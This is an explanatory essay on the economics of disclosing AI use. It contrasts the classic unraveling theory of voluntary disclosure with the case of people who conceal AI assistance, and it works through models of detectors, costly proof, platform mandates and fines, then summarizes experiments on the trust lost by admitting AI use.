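# Who discloses AI use when audiences penalize it

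## The theory that silence is read as bad news

Disclosing AI use means telling clients, readers or customers that an AI system made, or helped make, what they are getting. When a freelance designer makes a logo with an image generator, for example, the client cannot tell this from the file, and would pay less if they knew that a machine did much of the drawing. Such a loss, whether in pay, trust or ratings, is the disclosure penalty. The designer can disclose and accept the penalty, or send the logo without mentioning the generator, which is concealment even if no rule requires disclosure.

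The designer is a deployer, a person or organization that uses an AI system to make something or to deal with others. A deployer's audience may be a client, reader, backer or journal editor. The developer, the organization that built the image generator, could also disclose, for instance by placing a hidden signal in every picture, and its audience is anyone who later comes across one. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as writing code or talking to customers, may be able to tell the person it is dealing with that it is an AI. The regime is voluntary unless a mandate, a rule set by a state, platform, publisher or project, requires one of them to disclose.

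A well-known result in economics suggests that some people will disclose facts that lower the price they get, even when disclosure is voluntary. It concerns ordinary sellers who know more than their buyers about the quality of their goods.

### How silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with boxes of apples. A single seller offers a closed box. Buyers can see from its size that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may print the exact number on the box, print a vaguer statement such as "at least three apples", or leave the box blank, but may not print anything false. Buyers should conclude that a blank box is empty, because a seller with any apples would have done better by printing the number. By the same reasoning, a box marked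 "at least six" contains exactly six.

Suppose five sellers have goods worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 dollars to a buyer who cannot tell the goods apart. The buyer pays each silent seller the average value of the goods held by all the silent sellers. If all five stay silent, each receives 60 dollars. The seller with the best goods can get 100 dollars by proving what they are worth, and does so. The average value of the remaining goods is 50 dollars, so the price for the four silent sellers falls to 50.

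| Value of the goods of those still silent | Price a silent seller receives | Next to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | 60 | the seller worth 100 |
| 80, 60, 40, 20 | 50 | the seller worth 80 |
| 60, 40, 20 | 40 | the seller worth 60 |
| 40, 20 | 30 | the seller worth 40 |
| 20 | 20 | nobody |

The seller worth 60 has no reason to disclose at first, because silence already brings in 60. Once better sellers disclose, buyers pay less than 60 to those who stay silent, so this seller discloses too. Economists call this process unraveling. Everyone but the worst type ends up disclosing, and it makes no difference whether the worst type does, because buyers have already worked out who is left.

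Grossman's general proof is by contradiction. It assumes that two sellers of different quality make the same statement, or both say nothing. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay some price between the two values, so the better seller receives less than the goods are worth. But that seller could have stated the exact quality and received the full value, so no shared statement can last. For this to work, buyers don't need experience of the market, but they must understand what each seller would gain by speaking. Grossman also assumed a monopolist who would never meet the same customer again, because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people, and the result still held.

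Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. He may withhold any of them but may not misreport them, and his commission grows with the quantity the buyer takes. If the buyer must respond sensibly to every report, the only possible outcome is full disclosure of the relevant facts. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is as unfavorable as it could be, a stance Milgrom called "extreme skepticism." Milgrom set aside another outcome, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore says nothing useful. He considered it unreasonable because a buyer who receives a precise and relevant report has every reason to use it.

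Grossman distinguished laws against lying from laws that compel sellers to disclose particular facts. In the apple market, a ban on false labels is enough, and a disclosure mandate would add nothing because sellers already disclose out of self-interest.

### What the result requires

The argument holds only if buyers can check claims, disclosure takes little money or effort, buyers know that the seller has the information, and buyers draw the right inference from silence. The example of the five sellers can show what happens when one of these conditions fails.

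The theory first requires that buyers be able to check what sellers claim. A seller can state the weight of a diamond and guarantee it in writing, and anyone with a scale can catch a lie. Buyers have no similar way to check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. If the seller whose goods are worth 20 can safely print "100", buyers will ignore every label and all five sellers will go on receiving 60 at most, so the good sellers can't stand out. (Under partial verifiability, sellers can prove some true statements but not others.) Grossman saw that even when buyers can't check quality, they may still be able to observe an event that depends on it, such as a breakdown or a lost lawsuit, and the seller can offer compensation if it happens. For example, a lawyer whose fee depends mostly on winning doesn't need to explain his record. In Grossman's model, buyers also treat anything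 less than a full warranty as a bad sign.

The cost of proof has a more gradual effect. Suppose proving quality costs 15 dollars. The sellers worth 100, 80 and 60 still do it. The seller worth 60 keeps 45 after paying for proof, compared with 40 for staying silent with the two sellers below. The seller worth 40 would keep only 25 after paying for proof, but gets 30 by staying silent with the worst seller. Unraveling stops there, with two sellers pooled. Limits on the buyer's attention have a related effect. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favorable ones and leaves out the rest.

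The theory requires buyers to know how much the seller knows. Milgrom acknowledged that his model takes this requirement to an extreme, since the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." If half of the sellers at each level of quality have no evidence to show, and buyers cannot tell which half, a silent seller may be hiding something or may have nothing to present. Buyers will then pay about 51 dollars for a silent seller's goods. Sellers with evidence that their goods are worth 60 dollars or more will show it, while those with evidence of 40 or 20 will withhold it and collect 51. Although these buyers are perfectly rational, they cannot punish the concealers without also punishing honest sellers who lack proof.

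Finally, buyers have to infer that silence is bad news. If they kept paying $60 for silence after the better sellers had spoken up, the two worst sellers would gain $20 and $40 by saying nothing. Buyers also have to think of the question. In an example from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, a cigarette brand that advertises its low tar reminds smokers that all cigarettes contain tar and that the other brands have said nothing about theirs. If no seller has raised the matter, buyers may not notice that the information is missing.

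### How far real sellers unravel

Sellers often fall well short of full disclosure, even where checking is easy. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a research review by Dranove and Jin (2010), begins its list of theoretical issues with why sellers do not disclose voluntarily through unraveling.

American salad dressing comes fairly close to the textbook case. Until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act took effect in 1994, food companies could choose whether to print nutrition facts on most products. Any laboratory could check fat content, and printing it cost little. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, combined label information with supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. When labeling was voluntary, every low-fat dressing carried a label, but most of the higher-fat dressings did not. The labeling of low-fat dressings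 fit Grossman and Milgrom's prediction, and Mathios treated unraveling as an important market mechanism, but it did not extend to most higher-fat dressings. Sales of the fattest dressings fell when labels became compulsory, which is hard to explain if shoppers had already taken a missing label to mean the worst. More likely, they had grouped the fattest dressings with less fatty ones that were also unlabeled.

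Restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County allows a closer comparison, because disclosure was voluntary in some places and compulsory in others at the same time. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Within weeks the county voted to make restaurants display their health inspection results, and from January 16, 1998 inspectors left a card after each visit: A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, B for the eighties, C for the seventies, and just the numerical score below that. Incorporated cities in the county could decide whether and when to adopt the display rule. In cities that had not yet adopted it, restaurants received the same official card but could choose whether to display it. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), followed 13,544 restaurants through the change, using inspection records and confidential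 sales-tax data.

Before the cards existed, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Where display was compulsory, revenue then rose by 5.7 percent at A-grade restaurants and by about 0.7 percent at B-grade ones, and fell by about 1 percent at C-grade ones. Where display was voluntary, revenue rose by 3.3 percent at A-grade restaurants, and Jin and Leslie found no statistically significant difference between them and restaurants with lower grades. Restaurants that hid a B or a C therefore did not do detectably worse than A-grade ones. Jin and Leslie suggested that diners could take a missing card to mean that the inspector had not visited yet, because news coverage had stressed that the cards were compulsory without explaining that they were optional in many cities.

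The inspection scores seem to fit the theory better, since they rose by nearly as much under voluntary display (3.25 points) as under compulsory display (4.40 points). Jin and Leslie did not count this as strong evidence either way, because restaurants in the voluntary cities may have been cleaning up in anticipation of a mandate. Also, after the cards were introduced, unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90, which suggests that some inspectors overlooked a violation to spare an owner a B. The revenue figures therefore seem the better guide to how customers interpreted silence.

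The mandate's health benefit is doubtful. Jin and Leslie originally estimated that compulsory cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by about 20 percent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, concluded that this estimate does not hold with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the cards were introduced, so illness there was likely to fall afterwards anyway. Ho and colleagues found the same decline in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading. In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion but reported that the fall in Los Angeles was pronounced only relative to central and northern California, and insignificant relative to the rest of the south.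 The finding that diners' spending followed the posted grades comes from different data.

High-quality sellers sometimes stay silent too, as a later case shows. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary hygiene grades, from A to D, in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that restaurants had their grades posted online after only 58 percent of the inspections that followed. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less often, but among those with A grades, the better ones disclosed less often than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues favored an explanation based partly on countersignaling, in which a seller shows confidence by not bothering to advertise. Countersignaling weakens unraveling for everyone else, because a diner who sees no grade can no longer be sure the restaurant is bad.

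Experiments can measure what people believe, which records of sales and postings do not show. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which a sender held private information and decided whether to share it with a receiver, who then had to act. They also asked both sides what they believed. Senders shared favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what they had not been told, so the senders who kept quiet had judged them correctly.

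Jin and colleagues qualified this finding by noting that receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. Buyers have a chance to learn to suspect silent sellers only if they discover what those sellers were hiding. A column about the experiments on the economics site VoxEU recommended that policymakers help customers understand what silence means, a lighter remedy than a mandate but one that leaves more of the work to customers. Whether AI use resembles the apples in the case of the designer with the logo depends on whether a rival who used no AI could prove it, and whether a client who was told nothing would ever find out.

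## Why the theory fails for AI use

Clients pay more for work made without AI, so a designer who draws a logo by hand would like them to know it. Grossman's apple seller, in the same position, prints the favorable information on the box, but the designer has nothing comparable to print. Even a folder of sketches proves little, since a generator can produce sketches too. A designer who did use a generator can show the client the prompts, and even a bare admission is believable, because hardly anyone would falsely confess to something that lowers the price. AI use is therefore a case of partial verifiability, in which people can credibly admit using AI but can seldom prove that they didn't.

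Unraveling requires the sellers with the best news to disclose first. When the best news is "no AI", those sellers can't leave the silent group, so a client who hears nothing must allow for the chance that the seller is one of them. Silence may look suspicious, but at worst the client concludes that a silent designer certainly used AI and pays the same price as after an admission. So an AI user who cares only about the price and can't be caught never gains by disclosing.

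### Evidence that only one side has

Economists have studied this kind of lopsided evidence since the 1980s. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) models situations in which the truth about a person limits which messages that person can send. Grossman's ban on false labels is one such limit. In the logo market, by contrast, designers can say "I used no AI" whether or not they used it, so the client learns nothing from the claim.

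Green and Laffont found the exact condition under which the revelation principle survives such limits. This principle lets someone designing rules consider only those under which everybody reports truthfully, because no other rules could achieve more. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggested that the condition may be too restrictive and studied rules under which reports need not be truthful. This leaves open the possibility that the best available rule for AI use is one that some people break.

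*Certifiable Pre‐Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez, 2014) identifies a class of situations in which full disclosure is possible exactly when the available evidence is rich enough. In the logo market, the only missing evidence is proof that a designer used no AI, but unraveling depends on that proof.

*Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) shows that a decision maker can learn the truth with surprisingly little proof when several informed speakers have conflicting interests, as the two sides in a trial do. A designer who sends a logo to a client, though, is usually the only speaker. A rival might be glad to contradict the designer but rarely knows how the logo was made.

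The client also can't determine whether AI was used just by examining the work more closely. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) describes human authorship as increasingly a credence attribute, which buyers cannot reliably judge from the product itself.

### The price of silence

Suppose that a logo is worth 100 dollars to a client who knows that its designer used no AI, and 60 dollars to one who knows that AI helped. Six designers in ten use AI. Clients know this proportion but not who belongs to it. If every designer keeps quiet, each logo sells for the average value:

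0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76 dollars

When clients hear nothing about AI use, they assign it a probability of 60 percent, which is the inference from silence. An AI user who discloses gets 60 dollars, 16 less than the 76 they would get by staying silent. Designers who used no AI each earn 24 dollars less than they would if clients could believe them.

Some AI users may dislike hiding things enough to disclose anyway. The next table follows 100 logos as more of their makers do so.

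| AI users who disclose | Silent logos made without AI | Silent logos made with AI | Inference from silence | Price of a silent logo | Cost of disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 60% | $76 | $16 |
| A third | 40 | 40 | 50% | $80 | $20 |
| Two thirds | 40 | 20 | 33% | $87 | $27 |
| Nearly all | 40 | Almost none | Near 0% | Almost $100 | Almost $40 |

In the earlier example of five sellers, every disclosure lowered the price silent sellers received and pushed the next seller to disclose. With AI use, each disclosure raises that price, because it removes an AI-assisted logo from the silent group and makes the rest look better. Concealment then becomes more profitable. The honest third each give up 20 dollars, while the designers who used no AI and the concealers all receive 80 dollars instead of 76. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) makes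 a similar argument about academics. The downsides of disclosure fall on the individual academic, while the benefits go to the research system as a whole, and the paper concludes that voluntary norms cannot correct this.

A more suspicious audience wouldn't solve the problem either. The VoxEU column recommended teaching customers what silence means, which makes sense where customers are too trusting. Clients who believed that only two designers in ten used AI would pay 92 dollars for a logo from a designer who didn't mention AI. Telling them the true share, 60 percent, would cut the cost of disclosure from 32 dollars to 16, but accurate beliefs couldn't cut it further. Clients would pay as little as 60 dollars only if they assumed that all silent designers used AI, which would be false for four in ten of them.

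This differs from the older theory in which some sellers have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without hurting the business. In his model, as Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets it out, a manager has no information with probability p and cannot prove it, like the earlier sellers without evidence. Informed managers disclose any value above a threshold T, which equals the price that investors pay after silence:

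T = [p × μ + (1 − p) × F(T) × E(x | x < T)] / [p + (1 − p) × F(T)]

Here μ is the average value of all firms, F(T) is the share of firms worth less than T, and E(x | x < T) is the average value of those firms. The formula is a weighted average of the value of firms with uninformed managers, which is μ on average, and the value of firms whose managers know they are worth less than T. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and half of the managers are uninformed, T is about 41. Informed managers of firms worth more than 41 disclose, and all other managers stay silent.

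The designers who used no AI resemble Dye's uninformed managers, because they have an innocent reason for silence that they can't demonstrate. But Dye's managers with good news can still prove it, and when they leave the silent group, its price falls from the average of 50 to 41. So even a manager with a value of 45 discloses. In the logo market, nobody with good news can prove it, so nobody leaves the silent group. Its price stays at the full average of 76, and disclosure disappears instead of shrinking. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) also includes readers' inference from silence in a model of coauthor teams.

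### Adding a detector

A detector is software that estimates whether someone used AI to make a text, image or piece of code. Suppose first that clients have a detector that never flags human work but misses some AI work. Suppose also that they pay only 40 dollars for a logo if the designer concealed AI use and got caught, compared with 60 dollars if the designer disclosed it. The 20-dollar difference is the exposure penalty, the extra loss people take when someone else reveals what they concealed.

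If the detector catches half of the concealed AI use, and every AI user conceals, then 40 human logos and 30 AI-assisted ones pass as unflagged. Their average value is (40 × 100 + 30 × 60) / 70, or about 83 dollars. A concealer has an even chance of receiving 83 or 40, which comes to about 61 dollars on average, slightly more than the 60 for disclosing. The general condition for breaking even, where d is the share of concealers that the detector catches, is:

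(1 − d) × [4,000 + 3,600 × (1 − d)] / [40 + 60 × (1 − d)] + 40 × d = 60

The solution is d = 0.54. If the catch rate is below about 54 percent, staying silent is better than disclosing, even though clients know about the detector and infer correctly from an unflagged logo.

When the detector's catch rate passes 54 percent, only some AI users start to disclose. As they do, unflagged logos become more valuable, which gives others a reason to keep concealing. At a catch rate of 60 percent, the market settles with about 56 percent of AI users still concealing. An unflagged logo then sells for 90 dollars, so a concealer earns an average of 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 60 dollars, the same as a discloser. Everyone discloses only when the catch rate reaches two thirds, because concealing then pays no more than disclosing, even if unflagged logos sell for 100 dollars.

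This argument depends on the exposure penalty. If clients paid a caught designer the same 60 dollars as an honest one, concealment would be the better choice at any catch rate short of certainty, because getting caught would be no worse than disclosing. Detection does encourage disclosure in related theory. For example, Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that firms reveal more of their bad news as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received any information.

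Real detectors also flag people who did nothing wrong, and their flags are least reliable where most people already comply. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) works through the case of peer review and finds that, at plausible rates of rule-breaking, even a strong detector flags more compliant authors than violators. For example, if 20 of 1,000 papers break a rule on AI, a detector that catches 90 percent of violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else will flag 18 violators and 49 innocent authors. The same detector would make a smaller share of false accusations in the logo market, where AI use is common. If all 60 AI users concealed it, clients would flag 54 AI-assisted logos and two human ones.

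### Paying for proof

Without the detector, designers who used no AI could buy proof of that, perhaps by having a trusted witness watch them work. If nobody else buys proof, a designer who does gets 100 dollars minus its cost, compared with 76 dollars for staying silent, so proof is worth buying if it costs less than 24 dollars. Once all such designers have bought it, only AI users remain silent. A designer without proof would then get only 60 dollars, which makes proof worth up to 40 dollars.

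If proof costs less than 24 dollars, every designer who used no AI buys it, and if it costs more than 40, nobody does. Between 24 and 40 there are two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what designers expect of each other. At a cost of 30, a designer who buys proof is left with 70 dollars. Silence is worth 76 dollars if nobody buys proof and 60 if every designer who used no AI does. The tipping point is when half of them buy it. The silent group then has 20 human logos and 60 AI-assisted ones, so silence is worth (20 × 100 + 60 × 60) / 80 = 70 dollars, the same as proof. If slightly more than half buy proof, the rest follow, and if slightly fewer do, the buyers stop.

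If everyone who can prove they didn't use AI does so, the audience can infer that anyone who stays silent used it. AI users then receive 60 dollars whether or not they disclose, so disclosure costs them nothing.

The classic model of costly disclosure, which Verrecchia published in 1983, covers cases like the earlier one in which proof cost 15 dollars. In Smith's simplified version, a firm discloses if its value exceeds a threshold T, where:

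T − c = E(x | x ≤ T)

The left side is what the firm at the threshold keeps after paying the disclosure cost c, and the right side is the price it would get if it stayed silent. Every firm in this model faces the same cost, but in the logo market only designers with good news bear a cost for disclosing it.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two traditions by assuming that only the sender knows the cost of disclosure. The price P that a silent sender receives then satisfies P = E(x | x < P + c), where x is the value of what the sender has and c is the cost. A cost that is the same for everyone gives Verrecchia's model, and a cost that is either zero or infinite gives Dye's. The framework also allows the cost to depend on x, as it does for AI use.

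Dye's version may be closer to the position of people who work without AI. Some of them have good evidence, such as a portrait painter who works in front of the sitter, while others can't get any no matter what they pay. If half of the designers who used no AI could prove it for free, the price paid to designers who say nothing would fall from 76 to 70 dollars. If nine in ten could, it would fall to 62.50, and disclosure would still cost an AI user 2.50. Unraveling is therefore nearly restored when most people who work without AI can prove it cheaply, even if a few can't prove it at all.

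Cheap proof is harder to provide than the example suggests, because it must also be hard to fake. For McGurk and Khachaturov, a human-made label is credible only if getting it costs human workers less than the premium it earns them and faking it costs AI users more than that premium. In the logo market, the premium over disclosed AI use is 40 dollars, so a certificate of human work would have to cost human workers less than 40 dollars to get and AI users more than 40 dollars to fake.

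When proof costs between 24 and 40 dollars, theory gives some reason to expect silence. Smith shows that if a costly-disclosure model has two equilibria, sellers prefer the one with less disclosure. At a cost of 30 dollars, every designer gets 76 dollars if all stay silent. If all provide proof, those who used no AI are left with 70 and those who used it with 60. Bertomeu and colleagues reach a similar result by supposing that a sender can propose a reasonable interpretation of silence to the audience, which selects the outcome where silent senders receive the highest price. They also warn against the common claim that disclosure costs always lead to concealment, since full disclosure can still be an equilibrium.

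### Creators who can choose not to use AI

In the logo example, the share of designers who use AI is fixed, but in practice a disclosure rule may also change who uses it. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built a model in which creators on a platform such as YouTube decide both whether to use AI and whether to admit it.

A work made without AI has a quality of 1 and costs c to make. A work made with AI has a quality of v and costs a fraction δ of c. Revenue rises with quality, and the platform keeps a share r of it. When viewers see an AI label, they value the work at a fraction f of its quality. This fraction varies evenly from 0 to 1 across creators and is lower for those whose viewers care more about authenticity.

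The platform's detector classifies each work correctly with probability β. If it catches a creator who broke a disclosure rule, viewers multiply the value of the work by a further fraction k, which is the model's exposure penalty, and the platform imposes a fine p. The three choices then pay:

- No AI: (1 − r) − c
- AI, concealed: (1 − r) × [β × (f × k × v − p) + (1 − β) × v] − δ × c
- AI, disclosed: (1 − r) × f × v − δ × c

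Let the platform keep 30 percent (r = 0.3), and let c = 0.5, δ = 0.6, β = 0.6, k = 0.8 and v = 1.2. AI work is then somewhat better than human work and 40 percent cheaper to make. Without a fine, working without AI pays 0.2, concealment pays about 0.036 + 0.403f, and disclosure pays 0.84f − 0.3. Concealment pays more than working without AI once f exceeds 0.41, and disclosure pays more than concealment once f exceeds 0.77. About 41 percent of creators therefore work without AI, 36 percent conceal their AI use, and the 23 percent whose viewers mind AI least disclose it.

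A fine of 0.2 lowers the payoff from concealment by 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.084, which is enough that no creator does best by concealing. The smallest fine that has this effect is about 0.18. Creators now choose between using no AI and disclosing it, with the switch at f = 0.5 / 0.84, or about 0.60. AI use falls from 59 to about 40 percent of creators, all of whom disclose it. Slightly more than half of the former concealers stop using AI instead of disclosing it.

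Wu and colleagues compare these outcomes with those on a platform that has no disclosure rule and labels whatever its detector flags. Their formulas give the following results for the same numbers.

| | No disclosure rule | Rule without a fine | Rule with a fine of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators who use no AI | 33% | 41% | 60% |
| Creators who use AI and don't say so | 67% | 36% | 0% |
| Creators who disclose AI use | 0% | 23% | 40% |
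| AI works that reach viewers unlabeled, as a share of all works | 27% | 14% | 0% |
| Platform revenue per work | 0.291 | 0.285 | 0.295 |
| Average creator profit | 0.315 | 0.283 | 0.269 |

The platform earns the most with an enforced rule, slightly less with no rule, and the least with an unenforced rule. Wu and colleagues prove that, throughout their model, creators as a group lose from the rule. The loss falls on those who would otherwise have used AI. For example, the profit of a creator with f = 0.6 falls from 0.34 without the rule to 0.20 with the fine.

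A mandate is best for the platform only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. With the numbers above, AI quality must be between about 0.71 and 1.29. Below this range, nobody uses AI anyway. Above it, the mandate discourages work that viewers would have valued highly, and the platform does better by relying on its detector alone. If the platform keeps the mandate, its best policy is to tolerate some concealment once quality passes 1.3 and to drop the fine entirely at about 2.0. The platform therefore has less reason to enforce disclosure as AI improves. This doesn't show that the public has less reason to want it enforced, because Wu and colleagues choose the fine to maximize the platform's profit.

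### Viewers who ignore silence, and free appeals

Creators who never use AI earn 0.2 in all three columns of the table. A rule against hiding AI use doesn't help them because viewers in the model infer nothing from a missing label. Viewers give unlabeled work its full value no matter how many creators hide their AI use, so there is no suspicion for the rule to remove. In the logo market, where clients do infer something from a missing label, a fully effective rule would raise the price of human work from 76 to 100 dollars.

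Real audiences seem to fall somewhere in between. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews two relevant earlier findings. When only some items in a set carry a warning, people find the unlabeled ones more credible, even if the experimenters have explained the labeling policy. And when Jakesch and colleagues attributed identical Airbnb profiles to either a human or an AI, the AI attribution reduced trust only among people who believed they were seeing a mixture of both. A disclosure rule that only some people follow could therefore help those who hide their AI use, because the labels on other people's work make their own look more human.

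The quality of the work matters too. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who saw pictures without labels tended to credit the ones they liked to humans, whatever the true source. The study does not establish whether liking a picture makes people think a human made it or the other way round. If liking comes first, the AI users with the most attractive output can most safely conceal their AI use, and the assumption that audiences infer nothing from silence fits them better than it fits the average creator.

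Voluntary disclosure is even less likely when the audience ignores silence. If clients in the logo market inferred nothing from silence, a logo with no disclosure would sell for 100 dollars, and disclosing AI use would cost the seller 40 dollars instead of 16. The detector would then have to catch two thirds of concealers, rather than 54 percent, before anyone preferred to disclose. Viewers do have good reason to be cautious about missing labels. As *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) points out, a screenshot can separate an image from its embedded data, so a missing label is not enough to conclude that nobody used AI.

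Wu and colleagues' other convenient assumption is that creators falsely accused of using AI can appeal for free and always win. To always win, they would need proof that they didn't use AI, which people usually lack. The detector in the model is equally accurate for human and AI work, so with β at 0.6 it wrongly flags 40 percent of the works made without AI. Even a modest cost of 0.1 per appeal would therefore take 0.04 from the average creator who used no AI, a fifth of the profit of 0.2.

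If creators cannot appeal false flags, the mandate could drive out the people it is meant to protect. For example, a creator who uses no AI might have viewers who would value a labeled work at 30 percent of its quality. If the platform and the viewers treated every false flag as concealed AI use, this creator's expected profit under a fine of 0.2 would be 0.7 × [0.4 × (0.3 × 0.8 − 0.2) + 0.6] − 0.5, or about −0.07, so the creator would do better to stop publishing.

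### What a mandate adds

When disclosure is voluntary, a designer who sends a logo without comment hasn't lied. Under a mandate, the same silence amounts to a claim that the designer used no AI, which the client can check no better than before. If all AI users are willing to make that claim falsely and nobody catches them, the mandate changes nothing, and a logo sent without comment still sells for 76 dollars.

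Some people, however, will leave a fact unmentioned but won't lie about it. If this is true of a quarter of the AI users, the mandate makes them disclose. The silent group then contains 40 human logos and 45 AI-assisted ones, with an average value of about 79 dollars. The mandate leads to more honest disclosure, but it also raises the reward for lying from 16 to 19 dollars. Without enforcement, the AI users who comply lose money, and part of it goes to those who lie.

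Enforcing disclosure changes what audiences can infer from anyone's silence. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds that when firms can be sued for failing to disclose bad news, they disclose less good news. A firm with good news has less need to announce it when a firm with bad news would have had to say so. An enforced mandate to disclose AI use would help designers who used none in the same way. If AI users reliably disclosed, clients could take silence as evidence of human work, giving these designers evidence they cannot produce themselves.

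The fine this requires depends heavily on detection. Suppose that all other AI users comply, so that a silent logo sells for 100 dollars, and that a concealer who gets caught receives 40 dollars and pays a fine. Concealment stops being profitable when the fine reaches 40 / d − 60 dollars, where d is again the probability of getting caught. At a catch rate of 50 percent, a fine of 20 dollars is enough. At 30 percent it has to be about 73 dollars, and at 10 percent 340, more than three times the price of the best logo. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that firms under a duty to disclose may still weigh the costs and benefits before they comply, and people who use AI may do the same.

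Who receives the penalty also matters. In *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, Dye (2015) modeled a seller who must compensate the buyer if an investigator finds that the seller withheld information. The investigator never accuses an innocent seller, and the damages are a multiple of what the buyer overpaid. In a wide range of cases, higher damages reduce disclosure, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more when a seller discloses nothing, and the higher price leads more sellers to withhold information. In the published version, *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (2017), Dye reported that a higher chance of getting caught has the same effect.

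The logo market can illustrate the first step if we leave out the drop to 40 dollars. If clients catch 40 percent of concealers and recover exactly what they overpaid, the price of a silent logo rises from 76 to about 81 dollars, because it now includes a chance of compensation. Concealers keep about 73 dollars on average after paying damages, still well above the 60 for disclosing. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024), in *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes*, responded to Dye with a model of court settlements in which greater liability does encourage disclosure, so the perverse effect depends on how the damages work. A fine paid to the state avoids this effect, because clients receive no compensation and so have no reason to pay more for a silent logo.

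## How much people lose by admitting AI use

The logo designer's losses from admitting AI use and from getting caught were only illustrative, but researchers have measured both with real audiences. Most of them find a disclosure penalty, which ranges from a few percent of a rating to four fifths of a seller's business and disappears in some settings.

### Trust in the person who discloses

Much of the evidence on trust comes from Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), they reported 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts and hiring managers. The tasks ranged from writing emails to estimating tax refunds and designing advertisements. In every experiment, participants had less trust in people or firms that disclosed AI use than in those that didn't.

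In one experiment, students judged a professor who had graded a test with AI, with a teaching assistant, or without mentioning any help. They trusted the professor less in the AI case than in either of the others, according to Glessmer's (2025) reading notes on the paper. The comparison with the assistant shows that students weren't simply objecting to a professor who hands over the grading. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, put the drop in trust at 16 percent. In other experiments, investors trusted firms 18 percent less when their ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 percent less. These figures measure trust, so they don't show how much less clients would pay a designer.

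In a follow-up experiment in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found that a small sign of AI use was enough to reduce trust. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and to read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Some participants saw that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a spinning loading icon. Average trust in the director was 15 percent lower with the disclosure (2.38 versus 2.81), a difference of just under half a standard deviation.

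Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to a drop in legitimacy, meaning the sense that someone's conduct is proper for their role. People expect a manager or a designer to use their own judgment, and admitting AI use draws attention to a departure from that expectation. The 2026 paper divides legitimacy into three perceptions: how typical the person's way of working is, how committed they are to the job, and how authentic they are. In this account, the audience first notices something unusual, then asks whether the person is lazy or insincere. The ratings in the dismissal experiment are consistent with that order but can't establish it, because Schilke and Reimann measured the three perceptions without varying them independently.

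They also conducted written interviews about a human resources manager who tells an acquaintance that she screens job applicants with ChatGPT. Of 130 people, 76 had concerns about whether this was appropriate, and some of them accused her of taking the easy route. The other 54 had no concerns. An average loss of trust may therefore combine a large loss among some people with no loss among others. Similarly, *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that disclosure lowered the average quality ratings of essays and stories and often made the ratings more varied. People who know their audience is tolerant can expect to lose much less than average by disclosing.

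In the 2025 experiments, trust fell even when people said that AI had only proofread the text, or that a human had reviewed the output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People who have no choice reveal little about their character by disclosing, but the audience still learns that they used AI.

In *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, an article for the business school EGADE, Schilke and Reimann wrote that neither familiarity with AI nor frequent use of it reduced the loss of trust. A favorable attitude to technology and a belief that AI is accurate did reduce it, but neither eliminated it. Distrust of machines can't be the whole explanation, because participants trusted a person who used AI even less than an AI that did the same task alone.

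### Sales, donations and hiring

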